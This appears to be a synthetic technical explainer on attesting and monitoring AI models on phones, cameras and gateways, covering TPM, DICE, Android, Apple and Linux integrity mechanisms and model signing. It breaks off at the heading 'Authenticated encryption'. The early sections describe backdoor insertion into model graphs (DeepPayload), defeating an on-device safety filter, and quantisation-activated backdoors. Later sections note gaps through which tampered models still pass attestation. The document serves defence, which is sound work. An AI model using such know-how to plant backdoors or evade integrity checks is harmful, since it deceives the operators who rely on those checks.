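# Remote attestation and integrity monitoring of AI models on devices

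## Models on devices, tampering, and what attestation is

In remote attestation, a device sends signed evidence of its state to a remote party, which compares that evidence with what an approved device should report. Integrity monitoring continues the checking while the device is in service. Both matter for AI because many models now run on hardware that their developers do not physically control, such as phones, cameras, vehicles and industrial controllers. The organisation that deploys such a model (the operator) may have a fleet of thousands of devices reporting to its server, and it needs a way to check whether each one still runs what it shipped. The operator's concern is tampering, a deliberate and unauthorised change to the model, to the software that runs it, or to the firmware, the low-level code that starts the hardware.

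### Why a model on a device is exposed

When a model runs on a server, the phone or camera sends it data and receives an answer, so an attacker who has the device has only that end of the exchange. Moving the model onto the device puts other parts of the system there too. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for AI on phones, lists the parts as the code that prepares the input, the model file, the runtime that executes it, and any hardware isolation the device offers. The model file usually has a standard format and contains the network's structure and its weights, the numbers produced by training.

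Malware with enough privileges, the device's owner and a thief can all reach all of this. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* that anyone with physical or privileged software access can copy the complete model from storage. Copying is theft rather than tampering, but the same access often lets an attacker write to storage as well as read it, and the attacker can practise on the stolen copy.

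The model file is only one of the things an attacker might change.

| Part | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine what the model recognises | New values for a few weights make a camera miss one kind of object |
| Model structure | Sets the order of operations | An extra branch overrides the answer when a chosen sign is in view |
| Preprocessing code | Resizes, rotates and normalises each image | Wrong colour scaling spoils every detection |
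| Decision thresholds | Turn a score into an action | An alarm threshold of 0.99 instead of 0.6 silences most alarms |
| Safety filters | Block forbidden inputs or outputs | A disabled filter lets an assistant answer what it should refuse |
| Inference runtime | Loads the model and runs it on the processor or accelerator | A patched runtime loads a different file |
| Firmware | Starts the hardware and loads the operating system | Altered firmware conceals changes further up |

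Researchers have demonstrated several of these. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that rebuilds a read-only model in writable form and then overwrites selected weights, without any training. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a study of preprocessing attacks on 320 apps with a success rate of 81.56%. These attacks leave the model file unchanged, so checking the file alone would not detect them. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) reports that an attacker with access to the model behind SafetyCore, an on-device safety filter, can make the filter ineffective relatively easily.

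### What studies of real apps found

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), an early large count of apps that carry models, examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. It searched each package for machine-learning libraries and model files, and found 1,468 apps with models. It told encrypted files from plain ones by measuring entropy, i.e. how close the bytes come to random noise. Encrypted files had entropy near the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while unencrypted ones typically had between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 apps (41%) had unprotected models, which could be stolen just by downloading and unpacking the app.

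To extract encrypted models, the researchers then ran 82 apps on their own phones and used a tool that hooks into a running program to look for the decrypted model in memory. They triggered the machine-learning function in 29 apps and extracted a model from 18 of those (62%, though the paper prints 66%). Because developers reuse the same commercial models, the extractions affected 347 apps. The 82 apps were not a random sample, since the researchers picked the Chinese apps for popularity and variety. Still, the difficulty is general, because an encrypted model has to be decrypted before ordinary software can run it.

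Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, went a step further and altered the models. Their attack inserts a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger of the attacker's choosing. Earlier backdoors required training the model. DeepPayload takes a finished model file apart into its graph of operations and adds a side branch from input to output. In that branch a small network of about 30,000 parameters looks for the trigger and produces a value x, positive when the trigger is there. Neural networks have no if-statement, so the attack builds one from arithmetic. It computes m = sign(relu(x)), which is 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise, and the model returns

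m · a + (1 − m) · b,

where a is the attacker's answer and b the original one.

The team found 116 apps with suitable TensorFlow models among 43,507 from Google Play. After they swapped in a backdoored model, 54 of the 116 (46.6%) still ran normally, including payment apps and a traffic-sign detector. On photographs from 30 volunteers, the trigger network was right 93.5% of the time for a red alert icon but only 78.5% for a handwritten sign. In separate tests on five standard models, the backdoor reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points and added less than 2 milliseconds of delay, too little for users to notice. VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, flagged none of the altered apps. Of the 62 failures, 34 were in apps with anti-repackaging checks, which for example crash the app if the package no longer carries the developer's signature. The team attributed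 most of the others to gaps in their prototype.

Neither team observed an attack on a device in service. Both worked on their own copies, and Huang and colleagues stress that altering a model is practical on an installation the attacker controls, but getting a repackaged app onto someone else's phone is more difficult and easier to detect.

Newer work adds limited evidence. *THEMIS* (2025) states that most on-device models in apps remain unprotected, but cites earlier studies to support this. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a 2024 study of 210,000 Android apps with extraction figures of 48.81% overall and 33.83% for unique models. Their systematic search found 17 attack papers that met their criteria, and they class only two, DeepPayload and the preprocessing study, as attacks on integrity. There is therefore broad evidence for theft but only a few demonstrations of tampering.

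### Three adversaries

Whether a check helps depends heavily on who is attacking. Three adversaries cover most cases.

Remote malware is hostile code that arrives over a network or inside an app, without the device owner's consent. In the worst case, it controls the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can hide from security tools that rely on the kernel. It cannot physically tamper with the device, so the hardware remains as manufactured.

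A device owner with full software control can do all of that, with unlimited time and privacy. Sun and colleagues were in this position when they instrumented apps on their own phones. A customer in the same position might want to remove a filter or avoid a licence fee. *ASGARD*, a system by Moon, Kim and colleagues for protecting models on Arm chips, is designed to defend against an attacker of roughly this strength, who controls the whole main operating system but cannot tamper with the accelerator or its wiring.

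An attacker with physical access, such as a thief, a dishonest repairer, or an owner with basic tools and some skill, can open the case, rewrite the storage chip, tap the connections between components, or disturb the power supply until the processor makes errors. Disturbing the power supply is one possible cause of bit flips, which are changes to single stored bits.

### Hashes, signatures, nonces and protected hardware

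Li and colleagues advise developers to check the model file's signature when the app runs. This stops a careless attacker, but an attacker who controls the operating system can patch out the check because it is software on the same device. Attestation moves the judgement to another machine and puts the measuring and signing out of the attacker's reach as far as possible.

Attestation relies on standard cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of a component, recorded before the device uses that component.

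A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A device signs its evidence with a private key called the attestation key, which must be kept in protected hardware because anyone who extracts it can sign whatever they like. With each request, the checking party sends a random number, called a nonce, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.

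A device can keep the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system. Moon and colleagues describe TEEs as protection against privileged software outside them and, to varying degrees, against physical attack. The variant they build on, protected KVM, protects only against software. In TrustZone, the TEE technology on many Arm chips, the isolated side typically has 10 to 32 megabytes of memory and no access to accelerators, so designers often leave at least part of the model's computation outside.

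Attestation is hard to do without some hardware support. A corrupted operating system that controls the processor can send a remote checker exactly the answer that a sound one would send (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*). The chain of checks has to start at a root of trust, which is some hardware or fixed code that everyone assumes is correct.

### Who does what, and one exchange

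The usual names for the parties come from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. It describes an architecture and leaves the message formats to others. Five of its roles matter here:

- The attester is the device that produces the evidence, a signed set of measurements and other claims.
- The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and issues a verdict (an "attestation result" in the document's terms).
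- The relying party uses the verdict to decide something, such as whether to accept data from the device.
- The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign.
- The reference value provider supplies the reference values, i.e. the measurements that approved components should produce.

One organisation can hold several roles. An operator might run the verifier, act as the relying party and supply the reference value for its own model, while the chip maker acts as endorser.

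Take a smart camera that detects intruders at a warehouse. In the factory the chip generates an attestation key that never leaves it, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. The operator registers the hashes of the approved firmware, runtime and model file with the verifier. Some months later:

1. The verifier generates a nonce and sends it to the camera.
2. The protected part of the camera collects the measurements. Some date from start-up, when each stage hashed the next before running it (measured boot); another is the hash of the model file.
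3. It signs the measurements together with the nonce, using the attestation key, and the camera sends the result back as evidence.
4. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares each measurement with its reference value.
5. The verifier issues its verdict, and the operator's server goes on accepting the camera's reports or flags the camera for inspection.

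If an attacker swaps in a backdoored model, its hash does not match the approved value and step 4 fails. If they edit the hash in the outgoing message, the signature is no longer valid. If they replay old evidence, the nonce is wrong. They could succeed by stealing the attestation key, or by corrupting the hashing code so that it reports the approved value for the backdoored model.

The nonce proves only that the camera signed the evidence after the verifier sent the number. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values inside may be much older, for instance from the last start-up. The state of the device can also change immediately after it signs. This is a serious limitation for a camera that runs for months between restarts, and Thomas and colleagues criticise boot-only evidence for this reason. Attestation alerts somebody who can act on an attack, but it does not prevent the attack.

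### Four claims that people confuse

"The camera passed attestation" could mean any of four things.

It could mean that the device is genuine. The certificate and the attestation key support this by indicating that the evidence came from hardware that the manufacturer made and vouches for. They do not show that the camera belongs to this operator or that it still hangs in the warehouse. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same maker. For that, the verifier needs a list of specific devices.

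It could mean that the software is approved, in the sense that every measured component matches a reference value. Approved software can still have vulnerabilities, and an attacker who exploits one after start-up may leave all the start-up measurements unchanged.

Passing attestation could mean that the model is unmodified, but only if something on the device measured the model, and many attestation schemes stop before reaching it. The layered example in RFC 9334 runs from read-only memory to the bootloader to the operating system kernel, and the document mentions an application as a possible further layer. A camera could pass a check that ends at the kernel with any model in its storage. If the check does include a hash of the model file, a match covers only that file. The operator would need to have the copy of the weights in memory, the preprocessing code and the alarm threshold measured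 as well.

Attestation cannot show that a model behaves well, because a hash identifies a file without indicating whether the network inside it is accurate, fair or free of backdoors. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays inactive in the full-precision version of a model and becomes active after routine 8-bit quantisation, which rounds the weights to make the model small enough for a phone. An operator could test the full version, ship the quantised one and register its hash as the reference value. Every camera in the fleet would then pass attestation while running a model with an active backdoor.

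## How a device proves its firmware and operating system

An attacker who corrupts the camera's hashing code can hide a backdoored model, so the operator needs proof of the firmware and operating system before relying on a hash of the model file. Devices produce that proof by measuring each piece of start-up software before it runs.

### Measured boot

When a device powers on, a small piece of fixed code runs before anything else. Nothing on the device checks this code, so it belongs to the root of trust. It hashes the bootloader, records the hash, and only then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same with the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can do the same with the programs it starts. Because of this order, a malicious component cannot run until its own hash is on record.

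The record needs protection too, because a malicious kernel could overwrite ordinary memory. PCs and industrial gateways usually keep it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, or an equivalent built into the processor, with registers of its own. The current version, TPM 2.0, has 24 of them, according to Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*. Software cannot set the start-up registers to a value of its choice. It can only extend them:

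new value = H(old value || H(component))

Here H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end. The start-up registers reset only when the device restarts.

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses numbers below 100 as measurements. To extend the register, the camera multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0, and the camera loads a bootloader (17), a kernel (42) and an inference runtime (58).

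| Start-up | Measurements in order | Register after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software | 17, 42, 58 | 17, 93, 37 |
| Altered kernel | 17, 43, 58 | 17, 94, 40 |
| Same components, last two swapped | 17, 58, 42 | 17, 09, 69 |

A small change in one component or in the order gives a different final value. The toy version is easy to cheat, though. The register holds 94 after the altered kernel, and a last component with the measurement 55 would bring it back to the approved 37. A real hash function makes such a component impractical to find.

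The altered kernel can still record a false measurement for the runtime, because the kernel is what measures it. But it cannot remove its own entry from the register. A verifier that finds one bad measurement should therefore distrust everything recorded after it.

### Recording and refusing

Measured boot records what loads but does not block it, so an altered kernel starts normally, and the operator finds out only by examining the register that holds the measurements. Verified boot, which PCs implement as UEFI Secure Boot, checks the signature on each component and halts the start-up if a signature is invalid.

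Verified boot protects a camera even when it is offline, but on its own it gives a remote server no evidence. It also accepts any component with a valid signature, including an old version with a known vulnerability, unless the device enforces a minimum version. Measured boot distinguishes between validly signed versions, so the operator can reject the old one. Many devices use both verified and measured boot. In Sasaki and colleagues' design, Secure Boot checks the bootloader and kernel, and the TPM records what started.

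### Quotes, keys and the event log

The TPM reports its registers by using its attestation key to sign a quote, a message that contains the selected register values and the verifier's nonce.

The verifier still has to know that the attestation key belongs to a real TPM and not to a program imitating one. Each TPM has an endorsement key, which the manufacturer can certify. During enrolment, a server checks the certificate and encrypts a secret that the TPM will release only if the attestation key is in the same chip as the endorsement key. The device shows that it is by returning the secret. In Keylime, an open-source TPM attestation system, the registrar handles this step. Keeping the keys separate also helps privacy, because a device can show different attestation keys to different parties without giving them all the same permanent identifier.

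The final register value reveals that something has changed but not what. The device therefore also sends an event log, which lists the measured components in order. The log needs no protection of its own because the verifier can check it against the quote:

1. It checks the signature on the quote, and the nonce.
2. It starts from the register's initial value and applies the extend formula to each log entry in turn.
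3. It compares the result with the signed register value, and rejects the log if they differ.
4. It compares each entry with the reference value for that component.

Suppose the camera with the altered kernel sends a quote with the value 40. A forged log of 17, 42 and 58 replays to 37, so it fails at step 3. An accurate log replays to 40 and passes step 3, but step 4 then identifies the kernel as the problem. Replay also makes updates easier, because an operator who approves a new kernel adds one reference value instead of working out the final register value for every combination of bootloader, kernel and runtime.

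### Variants by type of device

Few phones and hardly any microcontrollers have a separate TPM chip, and their makers have built other ways to produce signed evidence. The main schemes differ in what is signed, who signs it, and whether the evidence covers a model file.

| Scheme | Signed content | Signer | Model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM (PCs, gateways) | Register values and nonce | The TPM | Only if software measures it into a register |
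| DICE (microcontrollers) | Public key and measurement of each firmware layer | The layer below | If it is part of a measured layer |
| Android key attestation | Boot state, patch levels, app identity, nonce | The phone's protected hardware, with a key certified under Google's root | No field for it |
| Play Integrity (Android) | Verdict on the device, app and account | Google's server | No field for it |
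| App Attest (Apple) | App identity and version, new public key, nonce | Apple's server, then the device for each later request | No field for it |

### DICE on microcontrollers

The chip in a cheap sensor may have no room for a TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a specification from the industry consortium Trusted Computing Group, replaces the protected registers with a chain of secrets. During manufacture the chip gets a random secret s₀ that only its fixed start-up code can read. At power-on this code hashes the first layer of firmware and computes

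s₁ = F(s₀, H(layer 1)),

where F is a one-way function. It then locks s₀ until the next restart and passes s₁ to layer 1. Layer 1 computes s₂ = F(s₁, H(layer 2)), erases s₁ and passes s₂ on, and so forth.

Each layer's secret also yields a signing key for that layer. Before passing control to the next layer, a layer signs a certificate that contains the next layer's public key and measurement. The top layer signs the verifier's nonce, and the verifier follows the certificates down to one from the manufacturer.

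If an attacker alters layer 2, H(layer 2) changes, and so do s₂ and every key derived from it. Layer 1 will issue a certificate for the new key, but the measurement in it will not match the reference value. The altered layer cannot use the old key, because it would need s₁ to compute that key. An approved firmware update changes the keys in the same way, so the verifier has to handle new keys after each update.

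Developers of very small devices often compile the model's weights into the firmware image. Measuring the firmware then also measures the model, so a cheap sensor can give better evidence about its model than a phone does.

### Android key attestation

Android phones have their own form of verified boot, and key attestation lets a server see the result. An app asks the phone to generate a new key pair and passes along a nonce from the server. The phone's protected hardware returns a certificate for the new key, signed with the phone's attestation key. Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* defines an extension to this certificate, with fields for:

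- the key that verified the operating system, and a hash of what it verified
- whether the bootloader is locked, i.e. restricted to images that pass verification
- the boot state, which is verified, self-signed, unverified or failed
- the dates of the latest security patches
- the app that made the request
- the server's nonce.

No field contains the hash of a model. The newest versions have a moduleHash field, but it covers the names and versions of system packages. Servers can use the boot key to accept an alternative operating system, as GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* explains.

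The extension describes the device as it was when it generated the key. If a server checks a phone's certificate in January and still accepts signatures from the same key in June, its evidence about the operating system is five months old. To learn the current state, the server has to request a new key with a new nonce.

Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check the certificates on a separate server. The server has to confirm that the chain ends at a Google root certificate and that Google has not revoked any certificate in it. It should read only the attestation extension closest to the root, because an attacker who has a genuinely attested key could use it to sign another certificate with a false extension and add it to the end of the chain.

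The root certificate and the way phones get their attestation keys have both changed recently. Manufacturers used to install the keys in the factory, and some leaked. Under the newer method, remote key provisioning, a phone gets certificates for its attestation keys from Google's servers. Google divides the work between servers so that the one that checks a phone's identity does not receive its attestation keys (Android Developers Blog, 2022). Phones that launch with Android 16 support only remote provisioning, and Google can revoke a single phone's key.

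Google also introduced a new root certificate in February 2026. Under Google's schedule, phones with remote provisioning have used only the new root since 10 April 2026, while older phones with factory keys cannot switch from the old one. A verifier therefore has to trust both roots, because an operator's server that has only the old one will reject new phones that have nothing wrong with them.

### Play Integrity

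Most Android developers can use the Play Integrity API instead of processing these certificates themselves. This Google service collects the phone's evidence, evaluates it and returns a verdict to the app's server. Google is then the verifier, and the operator is a relying party that never sees the measurements. According to guidelines from BMI, the German interior ministry, a server that checks the verdict uses a key from the developer's Google Play account and has no certificate chain to follow.

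Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines the labels that a device can receive. On Android 13 and later they mean the following:

| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Basic | The phone has a Google attestation key. The bootloader may be unlocked and the operating system unverified |
| Device | Google has certified the device model, the bootloader is locked, and the manufacturer's certified system is running |
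| Strong | As for "device", plus security updates within the last year for all parts of the system |
| Virtual | An Android emulator on a PC passes Google's checks (only for Google Play Games for PC) |

A device that meets none of these gets an empty verdict. The basic label is weak evidence. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* warns that a phone with only the basic label might be acting as a proxy for a virtual copy of Android running elsewhere.

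Since May 2025, Google's definitions have required hardware-backed signals for all three phone labels on Android 13 and later, and the recent updates for the strong label. Google estimated that the change would reduce strong responses by about 14.5% but device responses by only 0.4%, because it already relied on hardware signals for most of these phones.

On Android 12 and earlier, a phone can get the strong label without a recent security update, so an operator who wants the label to guarantee one also has to check the Android version. The device label usually results from a hardware signature, but Google may issue temporary device verdicts based on other signals when the hardware-backed ones are unavailable.

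The verdict's app section gives the package name, the version and a hash of the developer's certificate, and shows whether they match what Google Play distributes. To tie a verdict to one request, the server supplies a nonce, or the app supplies a hash of the request.

In *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, Elliott and Lynch (2025), both product managers at Google, claim that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. They do not explain the comparison, and developers who adopt the service may well take other precautions that also reduce unauthorised use. The figure is also about apps, not AI models. Elliott and Lynch also say that developers who use Play Integrity did not have to do anything about the new root certificate, because Google handles the change for them.

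### App Attest

Apple's equivalent, App Attest, begins when the device creates a key pair for the app and keeps the private key in the Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor. Apple's developer session *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes the next steps. The app gets a nonce from its own server, and the device sends Apple a description of its hardware state from start-up. Apple's server checks this description and returns an attestation, which includes a certificate for the new key. The app's server then checks the attestation against Apple's root certificate.

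Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* lists the fields that the server receives, which mostly concern the app. They include a hash of the app's identifier and a counter. On iOS 27 and later, they also include the app's version and a launch category, which shows, for instance, whether the app came from the App Store or carries a developer's test signature. The server gets no hash of the operating system to compare with a reference value, so it relies on Apple's judgement of the device.

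Macs gained support only with macOS 27. Mac owners can turn off some operating system protections, so the certificate contains one more value for the server to check. This value matches a fixed string only if full security mode and System Integrity Protection, which blocks changes to system files, are both on.

After this first exchange, the app signs individual requests with its key, producing what Apple calls assertions. Each assertion covers the data that the app supplies and a counter that must increase every time, so an attacker cannot replay an old one. The device creates assertions locally, so Apple's server does not examine the device again for each request. Apple also acknowledges in *Assessing fraud risk* that an attacker who modifies the operating system might bypass the restrictions.

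### Models that an app downloads later

Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest cover the device and the app package. If the developer ships the model inside the package, the package's signature covers the model indirectly. An attacker who repackages an Android app with a backdoored model, as in DeepPayload, has to sign the new package with a different certificate, so Play Integrity would report an unrecognised version. If someone altered and re-signed an iPhone app, App Attest would show a different team identifier.

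Many apps download their models after installation, to keep the package small or to update the model without updating the app. The app keeps the model file in its data storage. An attacker who replaces the file does not change the package, its certificate or the boot hash, so every field the operator's server receives can be correct even though the model is wrong.

On a phone with a locked bootloader and a sound operating system, other apps cannot normally write to that storage, so a swap is still less likely when the verdict includes a device or strong label. This evidence is indirect, and it does not help if the attacker exploited a flaw after start-up or if the download itself was bad.

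### Measuring files while Linux runs

Gateways and many cameras run Linux, which has a tool for continuing the measurements after start-up. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is a part of the kernel that hashes files when programs open or execute them. Mao and Chang (2025), in *PDRIMA*, summarise its four functions:

- Collect: compute the hash of a file.
- Store: add the hash to a list and extend a TPM register with it.
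- Appraise: compare the hash with an approved value on the device itself.
- Attest: have the TPM sign the result for a remote verifier.

The verifier replays IMA's list against the register, as it does the start-up log. A policy determines what IMA measures, and its rules can refer to a file's path, type or owner and to the operation. The operator of the warehouse camera could write a rule for the model's folder. IMA would then hash the model when the runtime opens it, and the hash would appear in the evidence. Without a suitable rule, IMA does not measure the model, even if it is recording hundreds of other files.

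IMA measures a file when it is accessed. If a camera loads its model once and runs for three months, IMA measures the model file once at the start and does not check the copy of the weights in memory after that. IMA also depends on the kernel, so its entries become unreliable once an attacker has exploited a kernel flaw. Sasaki and colleagues cite a study of Keylime with IMA that found false alarms after ordinary updates and ways to evade detection.

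Their own system, PRA-TLS, deals with a related gap. Attestation of a TEE usually covers only the code inside it, so a malicious program can call genuine protected code and the attestation still succeeds. In the camera, altered software outside the TEE could send false images to a sound model inside it. PRA-TLS adds a background program that hashes the calling application each time it uses the TEE and includes the hash in the evidence. IMA measures this background program, and an access policy lets only that program request quotes from the TPM. The design assumes that attackers cannot alter the Linux kernel after start-up, so it does not protect against malware that exploits the kernel.

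### Measuring inside the TEE

On Arm chips with TrustZone, the isolated side runs its own small operating system and trusted applications. IMA in the main operating system cannot examine either. Some designs place the monitor inside the TEE to watch Linux, but researchers have also found exploitable flaws in TEE software, and a compromised TEE undermines every check that relies on it. According to Mao and Chang, the only earlier tool that measured a TrustZone TEE at runtime was OPTEE-RA, which covers little more than the individual application files.

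PDRIMA, which they published in December 2025, adds a monitor to OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone. The monitor hashes the TEE's kernel, its built-in services and each trusted application when they load. For a component with several segments it chains the hashes in the manner of a register:

result = H(…H(H(0 || S₁) || S₂)… || Sₙ)

The monitor also intercepts selected system calls and records their parameters and results, which can reveal unusual patterns of use. When a call arrives after a set interval has passed, the monitor hashes the component's fixed segments again and compares the result with the hash from loading. If the hashes differ, it blocks the call or raises an alert, depending on the policy.

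All of this goes into a log and into four virtual registers, one each for the kernel, the built-in services, the trusted applications and the recorded calls. The device signs the log and the registers together with a nonce. A trusted third party holds the reference values, replays the log and issues the verdict. The monitor can also compare components with a signed list on the device that gives each component's approved hash and minimum version. This stops an attacker from loading an old trusted application that has a valid signature and a known flaw.

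Mao and Chang tested a prototype on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small, inexpensive computer. With PDRIMA, initialising the TEE took 376 milliseconds instead of 285, about 32% longer. Loading a 51-kilobyte trusted application took 63 milliseconds without PDRIMA, 80 with measurement, and 88 when the monitor also compared the hash with its list. Most applications load only once, so these delays would hardly matter on a camera.

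The evidence that PDRIMA improves security is much weaker. The evaluation measured delays and did not test whether the prototype detects attacks. The monitor runs inside the TEE kernel that it measures, and that kernel's image contains the attestation key. An attacker who took over the kernel could probably switch off the monitor or sign false evidence. Mao and Chang also exclude physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing or power use) and changes made to a component between its check and its use.

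The PDRIMA paper does not discuss AI models. If a developer built a model's weights into the measured segments of a trusted application, PDRIMA's hashes would cover them. PDRIMA would not measure weights that the application loads afterwards as data.

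## How the model file is tied to that proof

A camera can prove which firmware and operating system it is running and still load the wrong model, because the weights often arrive later, as data. A program that the start-up measurements already cover therefore has to check the model file and record its hash before the runtime uses it. When releasing the model, the developer has to supply a reference for the program to compare the file with.

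### From release to loading

Besides the weights, a model usually includes a configuration file and, for a language model, a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. If the developer signed only the weights, an attacker could still change the other files.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers all of a model's files with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing tool hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, each entry pairs a file's path with its hash, so an attacker cannot swap two files within the bundle undetected. The signature is a separate file, so the developer does not have to repackage the model.

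NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how to check one, using a dashboard-camera model as the example. The user downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's certificate and runs an open-source tool. The certificate comes from the same service as the model, so an attacker who controls the download could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. An operator would be safer getting the certificate once and keeping it.

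A check on the operator's own server does not cover the copy that later reaches a device. The device has to repeat it, and the warehouse camera could do so as follows:

1. The operator puts the weights, the preprocessing settings and the alarm threshold into one bundle and signs the manifest.
2. The camera downloads the bundle, the manifest and the signature.
3. A loader program on the camera checks the signature with the operator's public key.
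4. It hashes each file and compares the result with the manifest.
5. It extends a TPM register with the hash of the manifest, adds an entry to the event log, and passes the files to the runtime.
6. When the verifier next asks for evidence, the TPM signs this register with the others, and the verifier compares the manifest's hash with its reference value.

Steps 3 and 4 let the camera reject a bad model even when the camera is offline, just as verified boot rejects a bad kernel. The operator learns from steps 5 and 6 which model the camera loaded. The manifest also covers the threshold, so an attacker who raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.99 has to change the manifest too.

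This works only if the software that the camera measures earlier includes the loader and the public key inside it. Otherwise an attacker could patch the loader to skip the signature check, and the log would not show it.

The loader also has to give the runtime the same bytes it hashed. If it hashes the file in storage and the runtime then opens the file again, an attacker with write access can replace the file between the two steps. Even a correct loader does not detect changes to the weights in memory after loading.

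### Old models with valid signatures

Suppose version 5 of the camera's model misses people who carry umbrellas, and version 6 fixes the problem. The signature on version 5 is still valid, as with an old bootloader, so if an attacker puts back the old files with their manifest and signature, they will pass steps 3 and 4. This is called a rollback attack. NVIDIA's signatures do not prevent it, because NVIDIA signs each version of a model separately.

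*fs-verity*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns that the built-in signature check in this Linux file-checking feature does not prevent someone from swapping one signed file for another. An attacker might not need an old version of an intruder-detection model, because the same operator may have signed a different model, such as one that counts lorries, that cannot detect intruders. The loader should therefore also check that the manifest is for the right task.

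A version counter prevents rollback. The device keeps a number in protected hardware, such as a TPM counter or a set of one-time fuses, which software can increase but never decrease. The signed bundle contains the model's version number, and the loader accepts it only if

version number ≥ counter.

Once version 6 is installed and working, the loader raises the counter to 6. It then rejects version 5 because 5 is less than 6, and an attacker cannot change the version number to 6 without invalidating the signature. The counter would not be safe in an ordinary file, because an attacker who can restore an old model can restore an old file too.

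The counter also stops the operator from going back to an earlier version. If version 6 turns out to be worse, the operator has to sign the old weights again as version 7, so it is sensible to raise the counter only after a trial period.

When Maruseac and colleagues described OMS in June 2025, they still hoped to add the model version and other details to the format. Until the format includes the version, a developer can put it in the configuration file, which the manifest covers.

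The operator can also delete version 5 from the reference values, as it would for an old kernel, but the verifier detects the old model only after the camera has loaded it.

### Three ways to check a large file

The method of checking a model file begins to matter when the file is large. A camera's detector may take up only a few megabytes, but a language model on a phone or an industrial gateway can take up several gigabytes.

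| Method | When the check happens | What can go into the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash over the whole file | Before the model starts | The file's hash | A delay at every load |
| Hash tree | As the system reads each block | A digest that the system already has | A corrupted block causes a failed read, not a wrong digest |
| Authenticated encryption | During decryption | A tag, or a hash that the device computes separately | Anyone with the key can make a valid file |

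#### One hash

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, timed the hashing of three language models on a server with an Intel Xeon processor. A 15 GB model took about 27 seconds, an 8 GB model 16 seconds and a 7.15 GB model 15 seconds, which is around 0.5 GB per second in each case. At that speed, a 4 GB model takes

4 GB ÷ 0.5 GB/s = 8 seconds.

This figure is for a server. An edge processor could be much slower, though some have dedicated hashing circuits. At a quarter of the speed, hashing the same file would take 32 seconds.

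Whether 8 or 32 seconds is acceptable depends on how often the device loads the model. It is easily acceptable for a camera that restarts every three months, but probably not for an assistant app that loads its model whenever the user opens it. In the server tests, the system hashed the 15 GB model only once per session, so attestation added about the same time to a single question (43 seconds instead of 15) as to a session of 50 questions (256 seconds instead of 227).

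#### Hash trees

A hash tree (or Merkle tree) lets a device check one part of a file without reading the rest. The Linux feature dm-verity uses a hash tree to protect a whole read-only partition, so it suits a model that ships with the operating system. Another feature, fs-verity, uses one to protect individual files on a writable partition, so it suits a model that the device downloads and updates separately.

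In the usual configuration, fs-verity divides the file into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. A hash is 32 bytes long, so 128 of them fit into a new block. The system hashes those blocks in turn and continues until one block is left, whose hash is the root. For a 4 GB model the numbers are:

| Level | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| Model file | 1,048,576 |
| First level of hashes | 8,192 |
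| Second level | 64 |
| Third level | 1 |

To check one block of weights, the system hashes that block and one block from each of the three levels above it, about 16 kilobytes in total. The tree adds about 1/127 to the file's size, or 34 megabytes for the 4 GB model. The final digest is a hash of the root, the file's size and a few other fields. The size is included because a small file containing only the top block of hashes would have the same root as the full model.

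The device has to hash the entire file to build the tree, but only once, when it installs the model. After that, the file is read-only, and reading the digest takes the same short time whatever the file's size. IMA, the Linux measurement tool, can add this digest to its list, so the verifier receives it like any other measurement.

The Linux kernel documentation recommends the method for large files of which a device uses only a small part, such as Android app packages with many translations. A single inference normally uses all of a model's layers, so for most models the device hashes nearly the whole file anyway. The method still avoids a long wait before the first read. The system also checks a block again if it has dropped it from memory and has to reread it from storage. This can catch a storage chip that returns different data the second time, which a single hash at loading would miss.

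An operator also has to interpret the results differently. If an attacker corrupts part of a protected model, the digest in the evidence is still the approved one, but the read fails and the model does not load. If the attacker replaces the whole file, the digest changes, or is missing if the new file has no tree, so the loader has to refuse files without a tree.

#### Authenticated encryption

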